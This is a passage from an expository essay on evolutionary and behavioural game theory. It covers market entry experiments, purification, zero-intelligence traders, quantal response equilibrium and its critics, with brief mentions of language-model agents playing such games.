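Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, πᵢ is the average payoff of that strategy, and π̄ is the average payoff in the whole population. The equation came from biology, where payoffs are numbers of offspring, but *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* lists other processes whose average behaviour it describes. Agents may copy others who are doing better, or repeat what has worked well for them before. The population can therefore follow much the same path under several different decision rules.

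Hawk-Dove is the usual example. Two animals, or two firms, want the same thing. A Hawk fights for it and a Dove gives way to a Hawk. The table shows the payoff to the row strategy.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | -1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share x of the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns -x + 2(1 - x) = 2 - 3x on average and a Dove earns 1 - x. The difference is 1 - 2x, and with two strategies the replicator equation becomes

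dx/dt = x(1 - x)(1 - 2x).

When a fifth of the population are Hawks, Hawks earn 1.4 and Doves earn 0.8, so the share of Hawks grows. When four fifths are Hawks, they earn -0.4 and Doves earn 0.2, so the share of Hawks shrinks. The population moves to x = 1/2, where both strategies earn 0.5, from any starting point except all Hawks or all Doves, and it returns there after a disturbance. The equation doesn't show whether half the animals always play Hawk or every animal plays Hawk half the time.

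The half-and-half mix is stable only if both sides are drawn from a single population. Suppose instead there are two roles, such as a firm already in a market and a firm thinking of joining it, with Hawk shares x and y. The equation for the first role is dx/dt = x(1 - x)(1 - 2y), and the second swaps x and y. If x is 0.6 and y is 0.4, x rises and y falls until everyone in the first role is a Hawk and everyone in the second is a Dove. Duffy and Hopkins describe the same self-reinforcing pattern in a two-player entry game. A half-and-half mix is therefore a good prediction for a population of anonymous agents who meet at random, but a bad one for two agents who know their roles.

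Nash's assumption of stable frequencies can also fail. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors, each strategy spreads by beating the one before it and then loses ground to the next, so the shares keep cycling. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives the example of side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three colours, each with a mating tactic that beats one of the others and loses to the third. An equilibrium cannot predict the share of orange males in a given year, though it might match the average over many years.

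### Mixtures without randomising

A population whose members each make a definite choice can also look as if its members are randomising to anyone who doesn't know what drives their choices. In *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Harsanyi (1973) added to each player's payoffs a small random amount that only that player sees. Each player then nearly always has one strictly best action and plays it, but to the other players, who can't see the private amount, this looks like a mixed strategy. Harsanyi proved that, in almost all games, any mixed equilibrium is the limit of such pure choices as the private amounts shrink to zero, a result game theorists call purification.

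In Hawk-Dove, suppose each agent gets an extra payoff of εa from playing Hawk, where ε is a small number and a varies evenly from 0 to 1 across agents. If x is the share of Hawks, an agent plays Hawk when 1 - 2x + εa is positive, so when a exceeds (2x - 1)/ε. The share of agents above that cutoff equals x when x is (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). When ε is 0.1, agents with a above 0.476 play Hawk and the rest play Dove, so 52.4 per cent of the population are Hawks. When ε is 0.01, the share is 50.2 per cent.

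How well this defends the individual reading depends on how long the private amounts last. If they change every round, as a mood might, each agent's record will look random. If they are permanent, as a taste for conflict might be, each agent does the same thing every time, so an opponent who meets it twice could predict its behaviour, and only the population is mixed. Foster's result for Gemma 4, whose choices followed the order of the options in the prompt, looks similar but is not purification, because the order had nothing to do with payoffs.

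Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, gave a different reason why randomising matters less when there are many players. In the games he studied, players move at once and each has private information that is independent of the others'. A player's payoff may depend on the proportion of others who choose each action, but not on which others do, and it must change only gradually as that proportion changes. Kalai proved that when the number of players is large, an equilibrium almost always produces choices that nobody would much want to revise, even after seeing what everyone else did. The equilibrium therefore still holds if some players move early, watch the others or can change their choices.

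The entry game meets Kalai's conditions only if each entrant matters less as the population grows. With 20 agents mixing independently, the number of entrants typically misses its average by about 2.2, which changes an entrant's payoff by 2.2r. Now take 2,000 agents, raise the capacity to 850, and let each entrant lower the payoff by r/100. The typical miss is about 22 entrants, but it changes the payoff by only 0.22r. An agent that finds it made the wrong choice has lost very little. If each entrant still lowered the payoff by the full r, the typical miss would cost 22r, and a great many agents would wish they had chosen differently. (Agents that share a model may also break the independence condition, and then a larger population would not help.)

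### The N* game

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran an early market entry experiment with the economists Richard Thaler and James Brander, and described it in 1988. *Why is behavioral game theory a game for economists?* (Nagatsu and Lisciandra, 2021) gives the details. Fifteen people decided, without communicating, whether to enter a market whose announced capacity, N*, varied between 3 and 12 during the session. Staying out paid 25 cents. Entering paid 25 cents, plus 50 cents for each place by which the number of entrants, E, fell short of N*, or minus 50 cents for each entrant above N*.

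Within a few rounds, E was close to N*. Nagatsu and Lisciandra report that it was more than N* - 2 and less than N* + 2 in the vast majority of rounds, and they treat this as what the mixed equilibrium implies. The mixed equilibrium does imply an average close to N*, but it is doubtful that it implies so narrow a spread. When N* is 8, each player in the mixed equilibrium enters with probability 7/14, and 15 people tossing fair coins would produce 7, 8 or 9 entrants only 55 per cent of the time. Kahneman's groups seem to have been in that range more often. However, *Innovation, Entry into Multiple Markets and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Pogrebna and Schade, 2009) gives his range as up to two either side of capacity. Coin-tossers would be in that wider range 79 per cent of the time, so whether the groups stayed closer to N* than the mixed equilibrium predicts depends on which reported range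 is correct.

In conversations afterwards, most players described winning strategies that had no foundation and no clear connection with the equilibrium. Kahneman called them excited and confused people who did not know what they were doing, and wrote that the result looked "almost like magic" to a psychologist. His evidence about individuals is weak because it consists of what they said, and people can follow a sensible rule without being able to describe it. Later experiments recorded each player's choices and compared them with the theory.

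### The experiments of 1995 to 1998

*Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* (Sundali, Rapoport and Seale, 1995) used groups of 20. Staying out paid 1 unit and entering paid 1 + 2(c - m), where c is the capacity and m the number of entrants. The capacity took each odd value from 1 to 19 once in every block of ten rounds. *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* (Sundali and Seale, 2004) later published some of the figures for three groups that played 100 rounds. The number of entrants differed from the nearest equilibrium number by an average of 2.1 in the first block, 0.8 in the second and less than 1 in the remaining blocks.

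If twenty agents all used the symmetric mixed equilibrium, they would miss the nearest equilibrium number by about 0.9 entrants on average across these capacities, by chance alone. The groups did about as well as this from the second block onwards, so neither their totals nor the typical size of their misses gives much reason to doubt that the players were randomising. The individual records do give reason to doubt it, because Sundali, Rapoport and Seale found that the players' decision policies differed considerably, and in the symmetric equilibrium everyone has the same policy.

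The 2004 study suggests how people who disagree can produce the total that equilibrium predicts. It used four new groups of 20 players, who could first announce whether they meant to enter and were paid for guessing the number of entrants to within one. Some guesses were far off, including a guess of 15 when the market had room for one entrant, but most players acted sensibly on their guesses. Those who expected more entrants than the capacity entered only 28 per cent of the time, and those who expected too few to fill the market entered 75 per cent of the time. These different expectations kept some players out and brought others in. Sundali and Seale concluded that the theory predicted aggregate entry amazingly well and explained individual behaviour poorly.

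*Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, the 1998 experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, tested whether the result depended on players being able to earn money by staying out of the market. Staying out earned money in some rounds and lost money in others, and aggregate play fit the equilibrium closely in both cases. The lasting differences between individuals count against the expectation that experience would turn each player into an equilibrium player. A simple learning model could account for how the population's behaviour shifted over time.

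In *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (Erev and Rapoport, 1998), groups of 12 played 20 rounds with a fixed capacity and varying information. According to Pogrebna and Schade, an earlier report of this work found that players converged quickly on equilibrium even when they did not know the payoff rule. Duffy and Hopkins report that average entry converged faster when players had more information, and that distance from the symmetric mixed equilibrium fell over time. Individual players switched between entering and staying out less and less often, which suggests they were settling into habits. Habits lasted for some groups in Duffy and Hopkins's longer experiment, but 20 rounds are too few to show whether they would have lasted here.

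In all these games the players had identical payoffs, so the theory could not predict which of them would enter. Rapoport, Seale and Winter, in *Coordination and learning behavior in large groups with asymmetric players*, gave players different incentives, which makes predictions about individuals possible. The players again coordinated remarkably well as a group, and the equilibrium again accounted for this. It accounted less well for the differences among players, which individual cutoff rules fitted better. This supports the population view more strongly than the symmetric experiments do, because here the equilibrium could predict individual behavior, and it did so less well than it predicted the behavior of the group.

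### Ochs's objection

The economist Jack Ochs reviewed these experiments in 1998 and concluded that Nash equilibrium does not produce the aggregate pattern. In the passage that Duffy and Hopkins quote, he points out that individual behaviour violates the best-response conditions in every experiment. If he is right, the aggregate results match the theory even though its central assumption, that each player best-responds, is false.

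In the entry game, suppose agents choose independently and the expected number of entrants is M. An agent that enters with probability p contributes p to M, so if it entered for certain, it would expect M - p + 1 entrants, including itself. It is indifferent between entering and staying out only if that number equals the capacity c, which gives p = M + 1 - c. So in any equilibrium, all agents that randomize must enter with the same probability. If M is 8 and c is 8.5, that probability is one half. An agent that enters 70 per cent of the time could gain by always entering, and one that enters 30 per cent of the time could gain by never entering. A group whose members randomize at different rates is not playing any equilibrium, whether pure, mixed or hybrid.

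The violation is real but small. Each of those two agents expects to gain only 0.2r by switching action in a given round, or 10 cents in Kahneman's game. It is also hard to notice. If the number of entrants has a standard deviation of 1.5, the payoff from entering varies by about 1.5r from round to round, and an agent would need about 225 rounds at the same capacity to be reasonably sure of a difference of 0.2r. Nobody in these experiments played that many. Ochs's objection shows that the players were not exactly at a Nash equilibrium. It is a much weaker objection to mass action, which from the start was meant to predict only approximate equilibrium among people learning from experience.

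### Traders with no intelligence

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) left the individual almost entirely out of their explanation of market efficiency. They ran double auctions among computer programs that made random bids and offers. Each buyer had a private value for the good, and each seller had a private cost. In one version, the programs could name any price in a wide range. In the other, a budget constraint kept buyers from bidding above their values and sellers from asking less than their costs. The programs had no memory, made no predictions and did not try to earn a profit.

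Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. Across five markets, human traders averaged about 98 per cent. Random traders with the budget constraint averaged nearly 99 per cent, and those without it about 78 per cent. So the rules of the auction and a ban on trading at a loss produced nearly all the efficiency that economists might have credited to clever traders. The constraint rules out harmful trades, and traders who keep making random bids and offers eventually find most of the useful ones.

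Prices in the constrained markets were noisier than in markets with human traders, but they drifted towards the equilibrium price within each trading period. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tended to trade early, so the remaining traders had values and costs close to the equilibrium price. This looks like a pure case of the population view, because prices approach equilibrium even though no individual trader responds to anything.

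Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero Is Not Enough*, showed that the price result depends on the shapes of the supply and demand curves. They calculated the average price that random bids and offers should produce, and found that it is close to the equilibrium price only when the curves are roughly mirror images, with demand falling about as steeply as supply rises. When they simulated markets with other curves, including flat ones, the random traders' prices did not match the equilibrium price.

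An extreme case shows why. Suppose ten sellers each have one unit that costs them $50, and six buyers each want one unit and value it at $100. Four sellers will not sell, so competition should push the price down to $50. But constrained random sellers never ask for less than $50 and usually ask for more, so trades happen at prices scattered between $50 and $100. All six buyers still get their unit, and the market obtains the full $300 of gains. It would score 100 per cent on efficiency with the wrong price throughout, because the price only determines how buyers and sellers divide the gains.

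Cliff and Bruten then gave their traders a simple rule for raising or lowering their target profit in response to recent bids and offers, and prices converged in the markets where random traders had failed. What a population-level match implies about the traders can therefore depend on which aggregate measure matches. Efficiency required almost nothing of them, while reaching the equilibrium price required either suitable supply and demand curves or traders who adjust. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* found that LLM agents converge less well than people in double auctions, so they presumably can't rely on the auction rules alone either.

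### Explanation or coincidence

At least in the entry game, not every decision rule would produce the equilibrium total. Fifteen people tossing fair coins would average 7.5 entrants whether the capacity was 4 or 11, but in Kahneman's game the number of entrants rose and fell with the capacity. So the equilibrium does explain something here, even though confused students can fill a market to capacity and random programs can trade efficiently.

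A more serious rival is the rule "enter with probability c/N". A player who follows it reads the capacity off the screen and ignores payoffs and other people, yet if everyone follows it, c players enter on average. This matches the equilibrium because the designers made entering a full market pay the same as staying out. If they raised the payoff for staying out by 3r and left the capacity unchanged, the equilibrium number would fall by three, but the rule would still produce an average of c entrants. Erev and Rapoport's experiment counts against the rule as a complete explanation, because players who did not know how payoffs worked still converged, so they must have been responding to what they earned.

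Kahneman's own answer was that the pattern existed "because no other pattern could be sustained", as Nagatsu and Lisciandra quote him. Whatever people are thinking, some of them can earn more by entering or leaving unless the total number of entrants is right. He thought that economists know this kind of explanation well and that psychologists, who look for regularities in individual behaviour, lack it.

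The groups' failure to earn more supports him. With 20 players, a capacity of 8 and the payoffs of the 1995 experiment, the group earns 20 units in total if eight players fill the market and 52 if only four enter. Sundali and Seale found no movement towards such profitable totals, in their own data or in earlier experiments. Unlike a vague tendency to coordinate, the equilibrium explains this, because with only four entrants each player outside could earn more by joining them.

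Kahneman's answer explains only the total, which many patterns of individual behaviour can sustain. It doesn't explain the speed of convergence, which was much of what seemed magical. As Nagatsu and Lisciandra observe, equilibrium analysis finds a resting point but often leaves open whether and how real players would reach it. To converge within a few rounds, people must respond to payoffs in the right direction and not all at once, which depends on their individual decision rules.

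Entry totals other than the equilibrium one can sometimes persist too. Pogrebna and Schade had groups of 14 choose between two markets with different entry costs, and allowed players to enter both. Over 48 rounds, the groups entered too often in most rounds and did not seem to converge on equilibrium, even though this pattern should have been unsustainable. Average behaviour across all players was still consistent with the mixed equilibrium, but the equilibrium did not account for the differences between individuals.

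Kahneman's answer also doesn't apply when the participants have had no chance to adjust. Nagatsu and Lisciandra discuss a textbook model by Martin Osborne in which n people witness a crime, and each wants somebody to call the police but would rather not be the one who does. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each witness is indifferent between calling and not calling, so the probability that nobody else calls must equal the cost of calling divided by the benefit of a call. If that ratio is 0.1, the probability that nobody calls at all is 1 per cent with two witnesses and 7.7 per cent with ten. Osborne argues that psychological accounts of why bystanders fail to help leave out this equilibrium effect. But most witnesses to a serious crime have never seen one before, and they can't try again if nobody calls. Nothing in that situation would push the number of callers back to its equilibrium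 level, so a match with the model would need some other explanation.

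## Equilibria redefined for agents that make mistakes

Ochs objected that players in the entry experiments fail to best-respond. That rules out an exact Nash equilibrium, but it leaves room for other kinds. Several theorists let agents make mistakes while still requiring everyone's behaviour to fit together, so that agents respond to what the others really do. Goeree and Holt (1999), in *Stochastic game theory*, argue that relaxing perfect rationality and perfect foresight gives much better explanations of how people play, from their first attempts at a game to the pattern they settle into. (Level-k models, in which each agent assumes that the others reason less deeply than it does, give up the requirement of fitting together as well.)

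### Quantal response equilibrium

In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) adapted statistical models of individual choice to games. Each agent estimates the expected payoff of every action with some random error, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The more payoff a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each agent's choice probabilities are its noisy response to the other agents' choice probabilities.

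Most applications use the logit form. If uⱼ is the expected payoff of action j, an agent chooses it with probability

P(j) = exp(λuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ),

where the sum runs over all the agent's actions. The number λ is the agent's precision. When λ is zero, payoffs have no influence and every action is equally likely. With two actions, only the difference between their payoffs matters. If λ times that difference is 1, the agent picks the better action 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 3, 95 per cent of the time. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ means nothing without the units of payoff.

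McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE exists and that logit QRE approaches Nash equilibria as the errors shrink. In almost all games, following the QRE as λ rises gradually from zero leads to a single Nash equilibrium. In the entry game, if all agents behave alike, this path leads to the mixed equilibrium and not to any of the 125,970 pure ones. Other QREs lie close to the pure equilibria when λ is high, so QRE doesn't rule out sorting.

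### The entry game under three rules

Take the entry game again, with 20 agents and a capacity of 8.5. If the other 19 agents each enter with probability p, an agent expects entering to pay r(7.5 - 19p) more than staying out. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium this difference is zero and p is 0.395. In a symmetric logit QRE, p must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-λr(7.5 - 19p))).

When λr is 1, p is 0.413. Entering then yields 0.35r less than staying out, and each agent makes the mistake of entering in 41 per cent of rounds.

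In *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1998) modeled a different kind of mistake. In their sampling equilibrium, an agent tries each action once and adopts the one that paid more. It can choose wrongly because a good action may pay badly against the choices the other agents happen to make during the trial. In the entry game, entering beats staying out when at most 7 of the other 19 agents enter. In equilibrium, the probability of this must equal p, the probability that each agent enters, which gives p = 0.419.

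| N = 20, c = 8.5 | Nash | Logit QRE, λr = 1 | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of entering | 0.395 | 0.413 | 0.419 |
| Average number of entrants | 7.9 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Expected gain from entering instead of staying out | 0 | -0.35r | -0.47r |

The number of entrants varies from round to round with a standard deviation of about 2.2. An observer would need about 150 rounds to distinguish Nash from QRE by average entry, and well over a thousand to distinguish QRE from sampling. A good match between average entry and Nash equilibrium is therefore little evidence for Nash over the alternatives.

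The three averages are close partly because the capacity is near half the number of agents. Even agents who toss coins would average 10 entrants. With a capacity of 3.5, Nash gives 2.6 entrants on average, QRE 4.1 and sampling 4.2, so a few dozen rounds would distinguish Nash from the others. Doubling r would then help to separate QRE from sampling. The QRE average falls to 3.5 because QRE agents make fewer mistakes when mistakes reduce their payoff more. The sampling average stays at 4.2 because sampling agents look only at which action gave the higher payoff.

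Osborne and Rubinstein give two interpretations of their equilibrium. The equilibrium probability is the same in both, but individual agents behave differently. In the first, newcomers keep joining a large population. Each tries every action, like a driver testing the routes to a new job, and then sticks with the one that worked best. About 42 per cent of agents would always enter and the rest never would. In the second, an agent samples mentally, using past experience to associate each action with a result. If it repeats this process every round, its choices will look random.

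A sampling agent needs to know only what its actions are, not that it is playing against anyone, so it can make quite large mistakes. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people have two books each and decide how many to give to the other. Each values their own books at 1 and the other person's at 3, so giving nothing is best whatever the other person does. Yet in one sampling equilibrium, people give away one book 28 per cent of the time and both books 20 per cent of the time, because some of them tried giving books away when their partner happened to be generous.

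### Mistaken expectations

Jehiel's *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* describes agents that optimise correctly but have mistaken expectations about how others behave. An agent groups situations into analogy classes and learns only how others behave on average in each class. It then plays a best response as if they behaved that way in every situation in the class. In equilibrium, these averages are correct.

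Suppose the capacity in the entry game is 4.5 in half the rounds and 12.5 in the other half. Agents know the current capacity, but they put all rounds in one class when they predict each other's entry. If each agent expects the others to enter half the time, it expects 9.5 of them in the market. It stays out when the capacity is 4.5 and enters when it is 12.5. Every other agent does the same, so the market has no entrants in half the rounds and 20 in the other half. The agents' belief about average entry is exactly right, and they never find out that it is misleading.

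People in the entry experiments didn't behave like this. Their entry rose and fell with the capacity, so they must have distinguished between capacities to some extent. Artificial agents might not do so if, for example, a developer told each agent only the long-run entry rate. Such coarse feedback is one of Jehiel's reasons for expecting analogy classes. A difficulty for the theory is that the modeller has chosen the classes in nearly all applications so far, and a different choice can give a very different prediction.

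### When Nash fails in the aggregate

Nash equilibrium gets the total about right in the entry game, but it gets even the averages wrong in Goeree and Holt's (2001) matching-pennies experiment, which Foster later adapted for language models. It predicts that the row player chooses Top half the time, whatever the row player's prize, k. The table compares the percentages for people who played each version once with the predictions of a logit QRE with a precision of 2, measured in units of the base prize.

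| Prize k | Top: Nash | Top: QRE | Top: people | Left: Nash | Left: QRE | Left: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| 8 | 50 | 82 | 96 | 12.5 | 22 | 16 |
| 1.1 | 50 | 36 | 8 | 91 | 64 | 80 |

The mass-action interpretation doesn't reconcile the Nash prediction with the data here, because 96 per cent is already a population frequency. The prediction for column players is fairly good, though, so an experimenter who recorded only their choices might have concluded that the theory worked.

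QRE explains why a player's own prize matters. If row players chose Top half the time, column players would have no reason to prefer either action and would choose Left half the time. With k at 8, Top's expected payoff would then be far higher than Bottom's, so row players move towards Top, and column players respond by moving towards Right. Perfect optimisers would keep moving until Top had no advantage, but noisy players stop earlier, because without a payoff difference they would choose each action half the time.

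The logit form predicts the right direction in both unequal versions but understates the size. If both players have the same precision, no value of it puts Top above about 85 per cent when k is 8, or below about 35 per cent when k is 1.1. It also can't reproduce the behaviour of Foster's reasoning models, which chose Top in at least 95 per cent of their replies. Sampling does worse. If each player tries each action once, it predicts Top 56 per cent of the time for every k above 2, because the agent learns that the large prize is better but not by how much.

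Applying any of these equilibria to a game that people play only once is also odd, because they have no record of the other side's choices to respond to. Experiments in which people play repeatedly test QRE more fairly. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that QRE explained data from a variety of such games very well once they allowed for risk aversion. Risk aversion adds another parameter to estimate, but the estimates were stable across games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices, so it probably does more than improve the fit.

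### Twelve games and a correction

Selten and Chmura (2008) ran the largest comparison in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*. Each of 864 students in Bonn played one of 12 two-action games for 200 rounds. None of the games had a pure equilibrium. The students played in 108 independent groups of four row players and four column players, with opponents drawn at random from within the group.

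Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium and logit QRE with payoff sampling, action sampling and impulse balance. In payoff sampling, proposed by Osborne and Rubinstein, an agent tries each of its actions six times and adds up the payoffs. In action sampling, it recalls seven choices by opponents and plays the best response to them. Impulse balance involves no optimising. After each round, an agent has an impulse towards the action it didn't take if that action would have had a higher payoff, and losses count double. In equilibrium, the impulses in each direction are equal on average.

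In the first game, Nash equilibrium predicted that row players would choose Up 9.1 per cent of the time and column players would choose Left 90.9 per cent of the time. They did so 7.9 and 69.0 per cent of the time, respectively. Across all the games, Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash.

The ranking rested partly on computational errors. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment on *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected them and found that Nash clearly fitted worst, while the other four concepts fitted about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but thought "about equally well" overstated the similarity. In their new tests, both sampling concepts fitted better than QRE over all games, and QRE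 did not fit significantly better than any of the other three non-Nash concepts. They conceded that the tests don't strongly distinguish the four non-Nash concepts from one another.

The two sides also disagreed about impulse balance. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree found that in earlier experiments the other non-Nash concepts did better than impulse balance once they too gave extra weight to losses. Selten and colleagues replied that this result came from a single game and did not hold in the larger data set. The safest conclusion is that Nash equilibrium predicts group averages worse than several theories of imperfect choice, and that this experiment can't show which of those theories is right.

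It can settle even less about individuals. Selten and Chmura presume that players learn in complicated and differing ways, and ask only whether a simple concept can predict the resulting frequencies. They do not claim that a player uses the same mixed strategy throughout, or that all players in a role behave alike. Their scoring measures the distance between a prediction and the frequencies in a whole group, so a theory about how an agent samples its own memory can score best even if no player does this.

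### Whether QRE can fit anything

The good fit of QRE impressed many economists, and some wanted it to replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a good fit in one game may be uninformative. QRE itself doesn't specify the distribution of the errors. If a modeller may choose it freely, any pattern of behaviour in which every action has a positive probability matches some QRE. This remains true if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions, or if they may be correlated but must have the same distribution for every action.

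In the entry game, for example, suppose that all 20 agents enter 90 per cent of the time, although the capacity is 8.5. The average payoff from entering is then 9.6r lower than from staying out. Suppose also that each agent overrates entering by 10r with probability 0.9 and underrates it by 90r with probability 0.1, so that the errors average zero. Entering then looks better than staying out by 0.4r nine times in ten, so each agent enters 90 per cent of the time. This behaviour is therefore a QRE, although the average of 18 entrants is more than twice the capacity and the agents lose heavily.

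Haile and colleagues did not intend this as an argument against QRE itself. The logit form restricts behaviour, severely in some games, but a test that uses it is partly a test of the logit assumption. The restriction also weakens if researchers estimate a new precision, λ, for each version of a game, as many have done. Selten and colleagues point out that Brunner, Camerer and Goeree's estimates of λ ranged from 0 to 3.62 across a few sets of very simple games. Haile and colleagues suggest assuming that the errors keep the same distribution when payoffs change, and then testing the predicted changes in behaviour. For instance, if only one action's expected payoff rises, this assumption implies that agents will choose that action at least as often as before.

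Goeree, Holt and Palfrey responded to an early draft of this criticism with regular QRE, which restricts the choice probabilities directly. Every action must have a positive probability, and the probabilities must change smoothly with expected payoffs. An agent must choose an action more often when that action's expected payoff rises and those of the other actions stay the same. It must also choose better actions more often than worse ones. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, a chapter on the general theory, uses an asymmetric matching-pennies game to show that these conditions strongly limit what data the model can fit, even without the logit formula.

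They also rule out the 18 entrants. If p is above 0.395, entering has a lower expected payoff than staying out, so agents must enter less than half the time. If p is below 0.395, entering has the higher expected payoff, so agents would have to enter more than half the time, which contradicts p being below 0.395. If all agents behave alike, a regular QRE must therefore have between 7.9 and 10 entrants on average. An average of 7 over many rounds would contradict this prediction.

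M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2018, is more permissive about beliefs. An agent's beliefs may be wrong, and may differ from other agents' beliefs, as long as they rank its actions in the same order as the true expected payoffs. The agent must then choose higher-ranked actions with higher probability. The model has no precision parameter to estimate, and it predicts a region instead of a point. In the matching-pennies game with k at 8, Top must have a probability above one half and Left a probability between 1/8 and 1/2. That region covers 19 per cent of all possible combinations of the two probabilities. The behaviour of Goeree and Holt's subjects is inside it, and the Nash equilibrium is at one corner.

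These replies answer the charge that QRE can fit anything, but their predictions are somewhat less precise. M equilibrium, for example, would have been equally consistent with 55 or 96 per cent of people choosing Top.

### Noise within agents or differences between them

A QRE probability of 0.413 could mean that every agent enters with that probability, or that agents have different probabilities that average 0.413. Heterogeneous QRE allows for such differences by giving each agent its own precision. Suppose ten of the 20 agents in the entry game have zero precision and enter half the time, while the other ten have λr = 1.66 and enter 33 per cent of the time. The average is again 8.3 entrants, and the spread of the totals hardly changes.

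Haile and colleagues explain that the errors can stand for real influences on an agent's payoff that the modeller has left out, in which case they are not mistakes. QRE is then an ordinary equilibrium among agents with private information, like Harsanyi's. If the influences are permanent, each agent makes the same choice every time, at least until it learns what the others do.

| Average of 8.3 entrants in each case | How often an agent enters | How often it changes its action from one round to the next |
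|---|---|---|
| Every agent has λr = 1 | 41% of rounds | 48% of the time |
| Ten toss coins, ten have λr = 1.66 | 50% or 33% of rounds | 50% or 44% of the time |
| Permanent private payoffs | always or never | never |

A hundred rounds of individual records would usually be enough to tell these cases apart. If all agents had the same precision, about 95 per cent of them would enter between 32 and 51 times, and a much wider spread would point to lasting differences. Experimenters have often pooled their players' data, which hides such differences. Haile and colleagues note that pooling also prevents a test of the private-information reading, which requires different players' errors to be independent.

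The limited evidence suggests that differences between agents explain much of the noise. In the entry experiments of Rapoport and colleagues, players still differed after practice. Haile and colleagues also cite an experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber in which logit QRE with a single precision for all players failed to fit asymmetric two-action games, so the experimenters proposed different precisions for different players. Gemma 4 is the extreme case. In Foster's experiment, it followed the order of the options when k was 2, so fitting a QRE to its pooled choices would have meant treating differences between prompts as an agent's random errors.

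### Large populations

Computing an equilibrium is hard when thousands of agents must be modeled individually. Mean-field games avoid this by assuming infinitely many agents, so that each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population and no individual affects it. Eich, Fabian and colleagues (2025) extended QRE to these games in *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* because they considered perfect rationality implausible in many realistic situations. Their agents move through a series of states and, at each step, estimate with some error how much each action will earn over the remaining time.

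An agent that plans ahead has to predict its own future mistakes. Eich and colleagues give two versions, one in which the agent assumes it will keep choosing as noisily as everyone else and one in which it assumes it will act perfectly from the next step onwards. Both produce logit probabilities when the errors have the usual distribution. So does a third model, common in machine learning, in which agents make no errors but are rewarded for varying their actions. The models coincide when there is only one decision, so one-round games can't show which is right.

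Eich and colleagues also limit how far ahead the agents plan. Each agent plans a fixed number of steps, takes the first, and then plans again. As errors shrink and the planning horizon grows, all these equilibria approach the mean-field Nash equilibrium. If errors instead grow without limit, every action becomes equally likely.

In a large population, random variation matters less and the bias that QRE predicts is easier to see. The larger entry game has 2,000 agents and a capacity of 850, and each entrant lowers the payoff by r/100. Nash equilibrium gives an average of 849 entrants, and logit QRE with λr = 1 gives 875. This difference of 26 is slightly larger than the typical round-to-round variation of about 22 entrants, so three or four rounds would be enough to tell the two theories apart. With 20 agents, the same comparison took about 150 rounds.

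This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. In a mean-field game where each agent makes a single decision, the payoffs depend only on the share of the population that enters, so fixed habits would fit the model as well as randomising, as they did in the mean-field version of the bar problem. This is true even though the game also assumes that every agent follows the same policy, which makes it look like a theory of the individual.

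## The view that decision rules should be modelled instead of equilibrium

Some researchers would also drop the requirement that agents' behaviour be mutually consistent, which quantal response equilibrium and its relatives keep. They would instead specify each agent's decision rule, then calculate or simulate what a group of such agents does. If the group reaches an equilibrium, that is a by-product of the rules.

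Simon's 1955 paper contains an early example of a decision rule, in which a chooser takes the first satisfactory option it finds instead of comparing all its options. Reinhard Selten treated equilibrium as a theory of ideally rational players and wanted a separate theory of real players, built from experiments. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth argued for a game theory based on simple learning. They found in *Predicting How People Play Games* (1998) that even a learning rule with one adjustable number predicted people's play better than equilibrium did.

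Heuristics researchers add that a simple rule can be a sensible choice. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020), in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, compared rules in simulated games, including some where players did not know all the payoffs. Simple rules often did as well as more elaborate ones. One successful rule treats all the opponent's actions as equally likely and picks the agent's action with the highest average payoff. It doesn't use the opponent's payoffs, so it is unaffected when the agent doesn't know them.

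### The rules as procedures

Erev and Roth's basic rule is reinforcement, or doing more of what has earned a reward. An agent keeps a score for each action and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its score. It then adds its earnings to the score of the action it took. Suppose the scores for entering a market and staying out both start at 10, and the agent enters and earns 5. The score for entering rises to 15, so the probability of entering again is 15/25, or 60 per cent. If entering earns another 5, the probability rises to 67 per cent. Each payoff matters less as the scores grow, so the probabilities gradually stabilise. The agent doesn't need to know what determines its payoffs or that other agents exist. Players in Erev and Rapoport's entry game converged without knowing the payoff rule.

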